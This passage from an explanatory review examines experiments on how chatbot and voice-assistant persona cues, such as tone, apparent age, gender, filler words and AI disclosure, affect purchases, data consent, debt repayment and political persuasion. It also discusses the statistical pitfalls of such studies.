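The experiment assigned each shopper a voice at random, so it can still measure the effect of being given a particular voice. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat effect. They compare everyone assigned to a drug with everyone assigned to a placebo, including patients who forgot to take their pills.

This average effect on all customers is often what a company needs to know, because a shop that switches to a cheerful voice can't make every customer hear it as cheerful.

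A study that assigns people a chatbot voice without asking which tone they heard measures the effect of being given that voice, which may differ from the effect of hearing the tone. Too few people may notice that a voice is cheerful for the cheerfulness to affect sales, and if the cheerful voice sells better, that may be because it is clearer or faster.

### How much a misheard tone shrinks an effect

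Suppose that hearing a voice as positive raises a shopper's purchase rating from 4 to 5, a true effect of 1 point. Suppose also that 70 per cent of listeners hear the positive voice as positive, and 30 per cent hear the neutral voice that way. These figures are invented, because Pias and colleagues don't publish the real ones. The average ratings would be:

positive voice: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7

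neutral voice: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3

The experiment would show a gap of (0.7 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.4 points. That is less than half the actual effect, even though the experiment and the analysis contain no mistakes.

Smaller effects take more people to detect, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A gap of 0.4 points therefore takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many people as a gap of 1 point. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment needs about 64 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 1 point, and about 400 per group to detect a gap of 0.4.

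Genç and colleagues publish recognition rates for their fundraising chatbots, so the same calculation can be applied to real figures. When equal numbers of people judge each of two versions, the share of the true effect that remains is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, as above.

| Chatbot's trait | People who identified it correctly | Share of the true effect that would show | Increase in sample needed |
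|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic or pessimistic | 88.6% | 0.77 | 1.7 times |
| Emotional or rational | 73.6% | 0.47 | 4.5 times |
| Authoritative or submissive | 59.1% | 0.18 | 30 times |

If 360 people were enough to study a trait that everyone recognised, authority would take almost 11,000.

People may respond to chatbot traits that they cannot name. For example, a submissive chatbot that asks a lot of questions could influence someone who would not describe it as submissive.

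### Working back to the effect of the tone

A researcher who knows what share of people heard each voice as positive can correct for the shrinkage by dividing the measured effect by the difference between the two shares. In the invented example, 0.4 / (0.7 − 0.3) = 1, which is the true effect. Economists call this method instrumental variables.

The result describes only people who hear a difference in tone between the two voices, because only they can respond to it. If nobody hears the voices the wrong way round, 40 in 100 people hear a difference, 30 hear both voices as positive, and 30 hear neither as positive. People who find every voice cheerful might react to cheerfulness differently from those who hear a difference.

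Dividing also doesn't make up for a small sample, because it enlarges the margin of error along with the effect. The 0.4 is uncertain too. If 39 people had judged each voice, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between 70 and 30 per cent would run from about 0.2 to 0.6. The recovered effect could then be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2 points, even if the purchase ratings contained no error.

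A bigger problem is that the method fails if the voice also affects ratings in some way other than through the tone people hear. Suppose the positive voice is easier to understand, and this adds 0.2 points to the rating of everyone who listens to it, whatever tone they hear. The gap between the groups' average ratings becomes 0.6, and dividing by 0.4 gives an estimate of 1.5 instead of 1. The division turns an error of 0.2 into one of 0.5. If the voices were harder to tell apart, so that the share of people who heard a positive tone differed by only 0.2 between the groups, the estimate would be 2, double the true effect.

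Voices often differ in several ways at once. *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) compared an older kind of synthetic voice, assembled from recorded snippets of speech, with two more natural ones made by neural networks. The older voice spoke about 100 words a minute, while the neural ones spoke 150 and 180 and had a higher and more varied pitch. Fifty listeners found the neural voices more enjoyable, easier to understand and better suited to suggesting meals. If people preferred the meals that the neural voices suggested, we couldn't tell how much of this was due to the voices' naturalness and how much to their speed.

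### Telling voices apart and noticing persuasion

Detecting a tone can mean correctly identifying it, such as hearing that a voice is cheerful, or noticing that the tone is meant to persuade. The shopper who suspected an enthusiastic voice of trying to sell something did both, but many people probably notice only the cheerfulness. The usual manipulation check, "How cheerful did the assistant sound?", measures only whether people identified the tone.

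Two studies connected with the University of Luxembourg bear on whether people who can tell voices apart also resist their influence. The more recent, *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025), examined whether voice apps that ask for permission to use personal data could influence the answer by saying one word slightly faster.

The researchers first tested whether people could hear the change. Twenty-six listeners heard an original recording, then said which of two clips sounded more like it. Everyone chose correctly when a word in the altered clip ran at 60 per cent of its normal speed. When a word ran 20 per cent faster than normal, the published p-values imply that about 80 per cent chose correctly for "Accept" and about 70 per cent for "Decline".

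In the main experiment, 594 people in the UK listened to a request from an imaginary fitness app that ended "Please choose Decline or Accept". Some heard "Accept" spoken 20 per cent faster, some heard "Decline" spoken faster, and the rest heard both at normal speed. The researchers expected the slower word to stand out, so that more people would choose it. The request was also more or less intrusive. The mildest version asked for the user's fitness goals and gender and promised to delete them afterwards, while the most intrusive asked for a medical history to keep for ten years. These are the percentages who accepted:

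| Request | Normal speed | Faster "Decline" | Faster "Accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 87.3 | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Medium | 39.7 | 44.3 | 55.8 |
| Intrusive | 25.0 | 31.8 | 23.3 |

People seemed slightly more willing to accept whichever word was faster, which is not what the researchers had predicted. The differences were not significant for any of the three requests, and became significant (p = .047) only when the researchers merged the two altered versions after seeing that both had raised acceptance. This is weak evidence that the speed of a word changes people's choices, and the researchers advise caution.

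Participants also rated how much the speed of the two words had contributed to their decision. The average was 3.16 out of 7, with no significant difference between the groups. These ratings don't show that the voice influenced people without their knowledge. A simple average of the figures in the table gives an acceptance rate of 51 per cent at normal speed and 56 per cent with a faster word. Even if that gap is real, most people would have made the same choice at either speed, and were right to say that the speed hardly mattered. The question also seems a poor measure of whether people noticed the speed, since those who had heard both words at normal speed gave similar ratings.

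The experiment can't show whether people who were good at telling the versions apart resisted their influence, because the people who took the listening test weren't the ones who made the choices. The test was also much easier than real life, because its participants compared short clips with the original, while those who made the choices heard one version at the end of a message lasting almost 18 seconds.

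People can miss far more obvious things than a faster word. In the same researchers' earlier study of 343 people, some participants read or heard that an app would delete their data straight afterwards, then asked how long it would keep the data. People in that study also rated spoken requests as no more intrusive than written ones, but said they were less likely to accept a spoken request of medium intrusiveness.

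In the meal study, Dubiel and colleagues played pairs of suggestions to 101 people who hadn't rated the voices. For 73 of them, the older voice read one meal in each pair and a neural voice read the other. These 73 chose the neural voice's meal more often, an effect the researchers call small to medium (p = .033). But the test seems to count each person twice, once for their choices in favour of the neural voice and once for those against it. Counting each person once would give a p-value of about .07.

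When these people rated seven possible influences on their choices, the assistant's presentation came last on average. Dubiel and colleagues suggest that users underestimate the effect of a voice. This may be true, but presentation was rated significantly lower than only three of the other six influences, and people who had heard two kinds of voice rated it as more important than those who had heard only one (p = .017). Some of those who heard two probably noticed that the voices mattered. The question was also vague, because "the way the assistant presented the menu options" could refer to the wording.

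The meal study comes closer to a test of resistance, since the same people made the choices and rated the influences. Those who rated presentation as a stronger influence chose the neural voices' meals slightly more often, but the correlation was weak and not significant (.20). This gives no sign that awareness protects people, but participants who knew they liked a voice had no reason to resist it when choosing between two dinners.

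A better test would be to tell a random half of the participants that the company picked the voice to increase sales. If the voice affected them less than the others, knowing its purpose would seem to help people resist it.

### Should researchers ask about tone?

The obvious remedy for this uncertainty is a manipulation check, which here means asking participants which tone they heard. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, cite a survey in which more than 75 per cent of social psychologists called such checks necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. But only a third of the 614 empirical articles they examined from five psychology journals included one.

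Hauser and colleagues' main objection to asking people which tone they heard is that the question can change how they respond. Someone asked to rate an assistant's cheerfulness may guess that the study is about cheerful voices, and then try to help the researchers or prove them wrong. Even people who don't guess the study's purpose may start to think differently. Hauser and colleagues describe an experiment in which sadness made people less satisfied with their lives, but not if they had first described their feelings. Describing them seems to have reminded people where the sadness came from, so they didn't blame it on their lives.

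Something similar could happen in a shop. A cheerful voice might put a customer in a good mood and make them keener on a chair. If a researcher asks about the voice before asking about the chair, the customer may realise where the mood came from and discount it, which would remove the effect the question was meant to help explain. The question could also create an effect by drawing attention to a tone the customer would not otherwise have noticed.

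Attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless participants, may affect a study's results. Hauser and colleagues cite a study in which people who had passed such a check answered later questions more reflectively. Pias and colleagues put two checks among their recordings and dropped anyone who failed. If tone mostly sways people who aren't thinking hard, the remaining shoppers may have been less susceptible to it than ordinary customers.

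*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a replication of an experiment on how people judge the minds of animals, cites evidence that factual checks can make participants more attentive without weakening the effect being studied. But its own check asked what had happened to an animal in a story, a question that has a right answer and reveals little about the study's purpose. Asking whether a voice sounded cheerful is closer to the purpose of a study on tone, so the evidence on factual checks may not apply.

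The simplest solution is to wait until people have made their final choices before asking which tone they heard. The answers are less reliable because people may have forgotten the voice, and someone who has just refused to buy six products may remember it as gloomier than it was. For research on sales, this is usually still the better choice because it keeps the question from affecting purchases, the result that matters most.

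Researchers should then keep people who "failed" the check and use everyone's answers to estimate how much the effect has shrunk. People who hear a mildly cheerful voice as cheerful may be more attentive or better-tempered than those who don't, so dropping the others could undo the random assignment.

The other solution is to ask a separate sample which tone they hear, as Pias and colleagues and Genç and colleagues did. This can't contaminate the main experiment, and Hauser and colleagues recommend pilot tests of this kind. But the two samples need to come from the same population. In the voice-shopping study, 44 per cent of the people who rated the voices had stopped at high school or the equivalent, against 19 per cent of the shoppers. This may not affect how people hear tone, but randomly assigning people from a single pool would have made such a difference less likely.

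A separate sample probably also overestimates what shoppers notice, because people who have to judge a tone will listen for it, while shoppers are trying to find out whether the soap is any good. Researchers with enough participants could ask about tone before the purchase question in one random group and after it in another. If both groups made similar choices, asking about tone probably doesn't affect what people choose.

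### One voice standing for a whole category

Asking people which tone they heard wouldn't show whether the result applies to other voices. Many experiments have this weakness because they test only one example of each condition. The experiment with the two portraits of Dave, for instance, used a single face for each age.

Adding listeners can't make up for using too few voices. Suppose middle-aged and young voices are equally persuasive on average, but individual voices vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If an experimenter picks one of each at random, the gap between the two will have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42 points. With ten voices in each category, the standard deviation of the gap between the category averages falls to about 0.13. An experiment with one voice per category and a million listeners would measure the gap between those two voices precisely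 but provide little evidence about the effect of age.

Pias and colleagues did better than most by testing three voices for each combination of tone, age, gender and review type, and by using six products so that their result wouldn't depend on a single product. However, their statistical model allowed for random differences between participants but not between voices, so it may overstate how well the results would hold with new voices. The permission-request experiment used a single British female voice, and the meal study used three male ones.

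Pitch causes a related problem, because it affects a voice's apparent age, gender and tone at once. Designers could vary pitch and speed separately, but many of the combinations would sound unnatural. Having the same listeners rate every voice for age, gender, tone and clarity is more practical, and would at least let researchers see which of these changed together.

Designers' intentions are a poor substitute for such ratings. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, argue that researchers must find out whether people hear a voice as gender-ambiguous before studying its effects. They also examined whether that perception depends on the topic and on the listener's age, gender and stereotypes.

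The effect of one cue can also depend on the others. In *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, nonverbal cues made a chatbot seem less human on their own, but more human when combined with verbal cues or a human identity. A voice that sounds warm when tested alone might therefore sound different with a name, a face and a sales script.

### Imagined choices, single sessions and one culture

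Participants in the voice-shopping, permission and meal studies did not actually buy, install or eat what they chose, and they did not have to speak to the assistant. In the permission experiment, they clicked a button and could replay the request as often as they liked, whereas Amazon's spoken permission requests switch the user to a phone app after eight seconds of silence. Time pressure might make people rely more on the voice.

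These studies also lasted only one session each, so they can't show whether an effect would last or was a reaction to novelty. Leschanowsky and colleagues think that people may have been wary of spoken requests because they were new, and might accept them more readily after hearing dozens. A cheerful voice might instead become tiresome with repetition.

Finally, the shoppers were American and the people who answered the permission requests lived in the UK. Pias and colleagues cite research in which Japanese listeners paid more attention to emotional tone than Dutch listeners, and other work in which speakers of different languages disagreed about how positive the same voice sounded. The share of people who hear a tone as intended may therefore vary by country. If the gap in the invented example were 0.4 in one country and 0.2 in another, the same voices would have half the effect in the second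 country, even if customers in both responded equally to the tone they heard.

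## Field experiments: answering, buying and repaying

Very few participants in the experiments so far were real customers. Most took part for a fee or course credit, and their purchases were usually hypothetical. Field experiments test persona cues on people who are dealing with a company for their own reasons, can hang up on its chatbot, and pay for anything they buy.

Outbound calls, in which a company rings its customers, suit this kind of research well because a program can dial thousands of numbers and assign each person a voice at random, and the company can record who stays on the line and who accepts its offer.

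### Do people stay on the line?

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to different versions of a chatbot call from YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. Following a script, the chatbot asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, described a load, and promised that someone would get in touch about the price. The sample calls in the paper last less than a minute.

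Some drivers heard the plain script. In the other versions, the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, used interjections (Chinese equivalents of "eh", "well" and "super"), used filler words ("so, um" and "that, uh"), or combined these. The first row below gives approximate percentages for the plain script, and the other rows give the change in percentage points:

| Version of the call | Driver responded | Driver was interested in the load |
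|---|---|---|
| Plain script | 85 | 35 |
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, filler words and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosing that the chatbot wasn't human cut the response rate from 85 to 74 per cent. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where Xu works, reports that drivers were more likely to hang up when the chatbot disclosed this.

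But disclosure didn't clearly reduce the share of drivers who were interested in the load. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.0. The estimates seem to cover all 10,703 drivers in the analysis, including those who hung up, so the drivers who hung up probably would have turned the load down anyway. If so, the 11-point drop in responses overstates how much disclosure hurt the platform.

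Disclosure had a much larger effect in an experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues (2019), where, according to *Selling in the Wild* (2026), early disclosure cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers in that experiment were deciding whether to take a loan, while the truck drivers only had to agree to hear more. The disclosure to the drivers was also rather muddled. The chatbot introduced itself as an AI customer service agent but then called itself "the dispatcher", as it did in every other version, so some drivers may not have realised they were talking to a machine.

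Filler words worked best on their own, raising interest from about 35 to 55 per cent. Adding interjections lowered it by about 6 points, a significant drop, so making a chatbot sound human in more ways doesn't always help.

UNC Kenan-Flagler's article describes the benefit of humanlike speech as similar with and without disclosure. That is true of interest in the load, but disclosure still lowered the humanlike chatbot's response rate by about 5.5 points, half the drop for the plain chatbot.

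Xu and colleagues also report that humanlike speech made conversations at least 24.9 per cent longer. Length alone is a poor measure of engagement, since a chatbot that keeps adding "that, uh" takes longer to finish its sentences. Interjections alone had no significant effect on length. Xu and colleagues suggest that humanlike speech increases trust, and found that drivers shared more information with the humanlike chatbots. Drivers may also have taken longer to realise that the caller was a machine, although the gain in interest persisted when this was disclosed.

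YunYou Freight then adopted the humanlike speech. Xu and colleagues compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the change, excluding the experiment. Responses rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4, which suggests that the benefit was more than a novelty effect. But this comparison has no control group, and drivers might be more interested in a load at some times of year than at others. In 2022, the platform's monthly orders ranged from 2,877 in February to 10,289 in July.

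### How long people talk to companion characters

Companion chatbots, which users talk to for company or entertainment, depend on engagement even more than sales calls do. Usage data, the main evidence on their apparent age and gender, can show which characters are popular but not why.

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (*Caught in a Mafia Romance*, 2026) studied Character.AI, a platform where users write characters for other people to chat with. They collected descriptions of 5.8 million characters, then analysed 1,468 of the most popular ones and a random sample of 1,000. The median popular character had exchanged almost 29 million messages with users, compared with 796 for the median character in the random sample.

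Kieserman and colleagues conclude that users want intimate role-play with young adult, masculine characters who have power over them, such as a cold and wealthy boss whose assistant the user plays. The evidence is a correlation between a character's traits and its popularity, because nobody assigned users to characters at random.

Several other things could explain it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) studied how the most engaged young users introduce themselves in the platform's Discord community and found that they are mostly female. On a platform with mostly male users, the most popular characters might be young women. Characters' existing fame could also contribute. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that roughly one in four of 2.1 million characters belonged to a specific fandom, so some already have an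 audience from a book or game.

The plot may also matter more than the character's age or gender. If stories about powerful bosses are popular and their writers usually make the boss a young man, young male characters will look popular even if users would enjoy the same story with an older woman. A proper test would give users the same character and plot but randomly vary the character's stated age or gender.

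*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with ChatGPT that mainly tested tone. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some used text, some a professional, neutral voice, and some an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. The researchers also randomly gave voice users either Ember, which sounds like a man, or Sol, which sounds like a woman.

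Participants spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The extra time with a voice doesn't necessarily mean more interest, because listening to an answer usually takes longer than reading it. Participants spent about 11 per cent longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but the two also differed in what they said.

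The five-minute instruction makes the result hard to apply to ordinary users. The overall average was 5.32 minutes, so many people probably did little more than they had to. Daily use hardly changed over the four weeks, which could mean that interest lasted or just that people kept following the instructions.

Most people will probably keep whatever tone a company chooses. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of British adults, 74.8 per cent of those who used language models at least weekly said they don't change the chatbot's tone settings. Of these regular users, 86.6 per cent mainly got replies as text, so findings about voices apply to a minority of everyday use.

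### No single best voice for sales calls

In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomised field experiments with 123,946 outbound chatbot calls. They varied the chatbot's phrasing, its emotional tone, and the apparent age and gender of its voice, and looked at how well it persuaded customers.

Statements worked better than questions or rhetorical questions. To invent an example, "This plan will save you money" would work better than "Would you like to save money?" or "Who doesn't want to save money?" Perhaps a question gives a busy customer an easy chance to say no. Designers choosing a voice may therefore also benefit from rewriting the script.

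Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a coquettish (playful and flirtatious) one. The stern tone's success doesn't fit a simple rule that warmer voices sell more. A coquettish voice may seem warm but insincere, especially from a stranger who wants money. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory study, exaggerating an emotional voice removed nearly all of its advantage in selling.

The voice's apparent age had no overall effect. This null result deserves more weight than those from the laboratory because the experiments involved so many calls. If Jia and colleagues spread the calls evenly, each experiment had about 25,000. An experiment of that size comparing two voices would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 per cent of customers agreeing to the offer, if that was the normal rate, to about 5.8 per cent. That is an effect of roughly 0.04 standard deviations,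 a fifth of what researchers usually call small.

However, opposite effects could cancel out within that average, as they did in Pias and colleagues' experiment, where sounding middle-aged helped male voices and hurt female ones.

The gender result is harder to reconcile with Pias and colleagues. Jia and colleagues found that the voice's gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. For example, a gentle voice might do better as a woman's and a stern one as a man's. If they varied age and gender together, their result implies that gender did not matter in combination with age, whereas it did for the reviews of hand soap. The field result would then count against the idea that middle-aged men and younger women make the best salespeople.

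The effects also depended on the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size or status of the city, and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend. Jia and colleagues conclude that no voice is best for everyone. They recommend that companies keep several voices and match them to the situation.

Matching the voice to the situation could easily work less well than expected in practice, although it sounds sensible. Four features of the voice and four of the situation make 16 combinations, so some of the apparent matches could be due to chance.

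Picking the best-performing voice adds to the problem. Suppose a company tries ten equally good voices on 1,000 customers each, and each voice persuades 5 per cent of customers on average. The luckiest voice will typically seem to persuade about 6 per cent. A manager who picks that voice will expect a gain of a fifth but get none. A company that chooses different voices for men, women, weekdays and weekends makes this mistake more often, because each choice rests on fewer calls. Testing the chosen voices again on new customers corrects this.

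Other features of a voice may matter more than its age. *How the Voice of Human and Artificial Intelligence Agents Impacts Customer* (Tong, 2023) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot sold credit cards. Customers bought more when its voice varied less in pitch, loudness and speed. The gain was larger when the chatbot also adapted its speech.

This seems to conflict with the truck-driver experiment, where hesitant fillers helped, but both results could hold because a chatbot can say "so, um" in an even voice. The outcomes also differed, since the credit card experiment recorded purchases and the truck drivers only expressed interest.

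Research on human salespeople suggests that the best voice also depends on whether the customer already knows the company. *Whispers in Your Mind* (2026) analysed more than 8,000 telephone calls in China and added a randomised experiment. Loud voices were associated with more purchases by both new and existing customers. Bright (roughly, sharper-sounding) voices were associated with more purchases by new customers, but less bright voices worked better on existing ones. A company that tests voices only on new customers might therefore choose one that works less well on existing customers.

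### Female voices in debt collection

Debt collection is a harder test of a chatbot's manner than sales, because people don't want the call. In *Does Bot Gender Matter?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues analysed 5,136 calls that AI voices made to people in China who were a day or two late with a payment. They measured whether the customer promised or agreed to repay.

Female voices raised the odds of a customer promising to repay by 28.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 54 per cent). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. About 52 per cent of all customers promised to repay, so the rise in odds implies that about 48 per cent promised when the voice was male and about 54 per cent when it was female, a gap of about 6 percentage points.

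Guo and colleagues didn't assign the voices at random. A designer and the client company chose one for each line of business. The researchers kept only the six lines that had switched between male and female voices, and each line used the same script for both. This removes many differences, such as the type of loan, but a company might still switch voices when customers are short of money for other reasons.

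The number of voices is also small. The calls came from 20 pairings of a voice with a line of business, and 15 of these had fewer than 300 calls available. The published margins of error appear to treat each call as independent, so they don't allow for the chance that one female voice was unusually pleasant. The provider describes some of its female voices as sweet and gentle, so it may not be possible to separate the effect of gender from that of tone. Guo and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for pitch, speed and loudness, but a voice can be gentle in other ways.

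Guo and colleagues argue that a female voice helps by reducing tension. Customers who heard one had 29 per cent lower odds of interrupting constantly and 24 per cent lower odds of using negative words. When the researchers added both signs of tension to their model, the coefficient for female voices fell by about a quarter, from 0.249 to 0.180, so tension probably explains some of the advantage but not most of it. The comparison is rough, because adding variables to this kind of model can change its coefficients for technical reasons.

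The advantage was larger on weekdays and with customers who were uncooperative at the start of the call. The weekday result fits Jia and colleagues' finding that the day of the week matters. The start of the call included the chatbot's introduction, so its voice may have been part of the reason some customers were uncooperative.

Female voices also seemed to help more with male customers, who made up 80 per cent of the sample, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051). If the difference is real, it goes against the theory that people respond best to their own gender.

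Guo and colleagues had data on promises to repay but not on actual repayment. They cite earlier research in which promises strongly predicted repayment, and their client companies told them the same.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay. Handing the calls to humans after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by an AI had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues suspect that people feel less bound by promises they make to an AI.

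Their study compares AI with humans and doesn't test different voices. Salient, a lending-software firm, makes the marketing claim in *I'm Sorry. Now Pay Me* (2025) that a slightly apologetic female voice in her mid-20s led to 22 per cent more completed payments in its own test of 6,600 calls.

### Political calls with the same prompt

Real men and women differ in how they argue as well as how they sound. Preece explains in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* that this makes it hard to tell which difference causes a gender gap in persuasion. With AI callers, a researcher can separate the two by changing the voice and keeping the instructions the same.

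*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a Brigham Young University experiment in which 4,300 people each had a live phone conversation with an AI that tried to change their mind on a political topic. Every AI had the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave it a male or a female voice.

The voice's gender made no overall difference to the AI's persuasiveness. With about 2,150 people per voice, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a Cohen's d of about 0.09, so any general advantage for either gender must be tiny. But female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. Videira and DeAndrea found the same asymmetry in assistants' credibility, which depended on the task only for very feminine assistants.

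The conversations were real, but participants knew they were in a study, and changing an opinion costs no money. The AI's words can also vary under the same prompt, because a language model writes new replies to whatever each person says. If people interrupt a female voice more often, for instance, the AI's argument will differ. The experiment measures the combined effect of the voice and any such reactions, which is the effect a campaign or company would get.

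### A female name on a human seller

The strongest evidence that a gender cue can change actual sales comes from a study of human sellers. *Customer Discrimination in the Workplace* (Kelley, Lane and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at an online travel agency in sub-Saharan Africa whose staff sell flights and hotels by text chat. Every day the researchers randomly changed the name customers saw for each agent. A web plug-in hid the assigned name from the agents, so they couldn't adapt their behaviour to it.

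Customers who saw a female name were half as likely to buy, with the purchase rate falling from 7.6 to 3.8 per cent. The study covered just over 2,000 customers, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. If half of them saw each kind of name, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 2 to 6 percentage points.

Customers also replied more slowly to female names, wrote less expressively and were less likely to move on to discussing a purchase. They didn't bargain harder or harass the agents more. Kelley and colleagues think that customers were less interested in dealing with a woman, perhaps without noticing it. Most of the agents were women, and the researchers estimate that the women would have outsold the men if customers had treated them equally.

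A name is the easiest persona cue to give a chatbot, but it is unclear whether companies should worry about choosing a female name such as Emma. The customers of the agency that Kelley and colleagues studied thought they were talking to a person, and they may hold a machine to other standards. Most of them were African, although the researchers found similar discrimination among customers from elsewhere. In Guo and colleagues' debt collection calls, female voices seemed to do better.

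The jobs may explain the difference. A travel agent has to seem competent enough to trust with an expensive booking, while a debt collector mainly has to keep an annoyed person talking. That fits the stereotypes that men are competent and women are warm, but the two studies also differ in country, medium and quality of evidence, so this explanation is a guess.

Researchers could also use hidden names to study chatbots. A language model told that it is called Emma may write more warmly, as Fadaei and colleagues' models did when playing feminine characters. Showing the name only on the customer's screen would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so any difference in sales would come from the customers.

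### What people say and what they do

Field results often look more dramatic than laboratory results, partly because of how researchers report them. Suppose customers' inclination to buy follows a bell curve and only the keenest 5 per cent buy. A voice that raises everyone's inclination by 0.1 standard deviations, a tiny effect in a laboratory, would increase the share of buyers to 6.1 per cent. A company could truthfully advertise this as a 22 per cent increase in sales.

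The same reasoning works in reverse, which makes it possible to put the field results on roughly the same scale as the laboratory ones:

| Cue | Outcome | Change | Approximate Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot discloses that it is an AI (Xu and colleagues) | Driver responds | 85% → 74% | −0.40 |
| Chatbot uses filler words (Xu and colleagues) | Driver is interested in a load | 35% → 55% | 0.50 |
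| Female chatbot voice, not randomised (Guo and colleagues) | Customer promises to repay | 48% → 54% | 0.16 |
| Female name on a human seller (Kelley and colleagues) | Customer buys | 7.6% → 3.8% | −0.34 |

These effects are small to medium, like many in the laboratory. When few people buy, a shift of only a third of a standard deviation is enough to halve sales.

The evidence is mixed on whether cues change what people say more than what they do. The largest effect in the table is on the outcome that committed people least. The truck drivers said they were interested before they knew the price, and could still refuse the load later. Gelbrich and colleagues' meta-analysis is also consistent with a larger effect on what people say, since customers rated chatbots worse than human staff but bought from them about as often. But in Kelley and colleagues' study, a name alone changed how much people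 spent.

Stated intentions can exaggerate an effect on behaviour even when they predict behaviour well. In an invented example, borrowers usually keep 80 per cent of their promises to repay. A male voice gets 48 promises from 100 people, and about 38 of those who promise pay. A female voice gets 54, but the six extra promises come from people who mostly want to end the call politely, and only 30 per cent of them pay. The female voice therefore brings in only about two more payments. Promises have risen by 12.5 per cent and payments by less than 5 per cent, although promises are still an excellent guide to who will pay. Nothing in Guo and colleagues' data rules out a gap of this kind.

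Customers in a field experiment can also leave. Participants in a laboratory study are paid for finishing, so nearly all of them hear the chatbot out, and the study can miss disclosure's effect on whether people stay. Among the truck drivers who responded, about 42 per cent were interested in the load after the plain script (35.4 out of 85.0) and 49 per cent after disclosure (36.2 out of 73.9), assuming that drivers who didn't respond counted as not interested. Analysing only those who stayed would wrongly suggest that disclosure makes people *more* interested.

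Customers also focus on the deal rather than the voice, which should make cues matter less in the field. But a real customer has to wonder whether the seller is honest and competent, which a participant imagining a purchase has little reason to do. Cues that seem to signal honesty or competence could therefore matter more when money is involved. These two effects may explain why gender made almost no difference when people imagined buying a book from Hans or Vicki, but a large one when customers were buying flights.

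Finally, a laboratory study usually compares one chatbot with another, while a shop may be choosing between a chatbot and nothing. *Selling in the Wild* cites an experiment on a large cross-border retail platform, where a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 per cent compared with no service. Most of the gain came from more visitors buying something, and returns and ratings didn't get worse. A shop without a chatbot would probably gain more from making sure a new one answers customers' questions than from choosing its age or gender.

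## Design ethics and the rules that apply

YunYou Freight kept its chatbot's filler words because they made truck drivers more interested in loads. Any company that tests voices on its customers can choose one the same way. Critics object that persona cues manipulate buyers, reinforce gender stereotypes and affect vulnerable people most. Most of the experimental evidence concerns manipulation.

### Manipulation or persuasion?

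Shoppers learn nothing about an office chair from the warmth or apparent age of the voice selling it. If they buy the chair because of the voice, something other than the chair's merits has changed their decision. Tone can also mislead people. An authoritative voice led many of Zhang and colleagues' participants to pick false answers, and a warm style made Yazan and colleagues' participants more likely to accept wrong ones.

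A pleasant voice may also make people worry less about their data. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (29 October 2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen's team at the University of Kansas. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness lowered perceived risk mainly through enjoyment rather than directly. Chen thinks users judge the technology by how comfortable it makes them feel because they can't see how it works.

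If Chen is right, this is a clear example of what critics mean, because a friendly voice gives users no information about who stores the recordings. But a survey can't fully support the headline. People who worry about eavesdropping probably enjoy their assistant less, which would produce the same correlation with cause and effect reversed. A survey of users also can't show whether their assistants really were risky, and it leaves out people too worried to use one. An earlier experiment by Leschanowsky and colleagues points the other way, since people were less willing to accept a moderately intrusive request when they heard it than when they read it.

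Designers can reply that every chatbot has a tone and any tone influences users. Even a flat one can make opinions sound like facts. Shop assistants smile at customers, and few people call that manipulation. Objecting to any influence beyond the product's merits would rule out nearly all selling, so critics need a way to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

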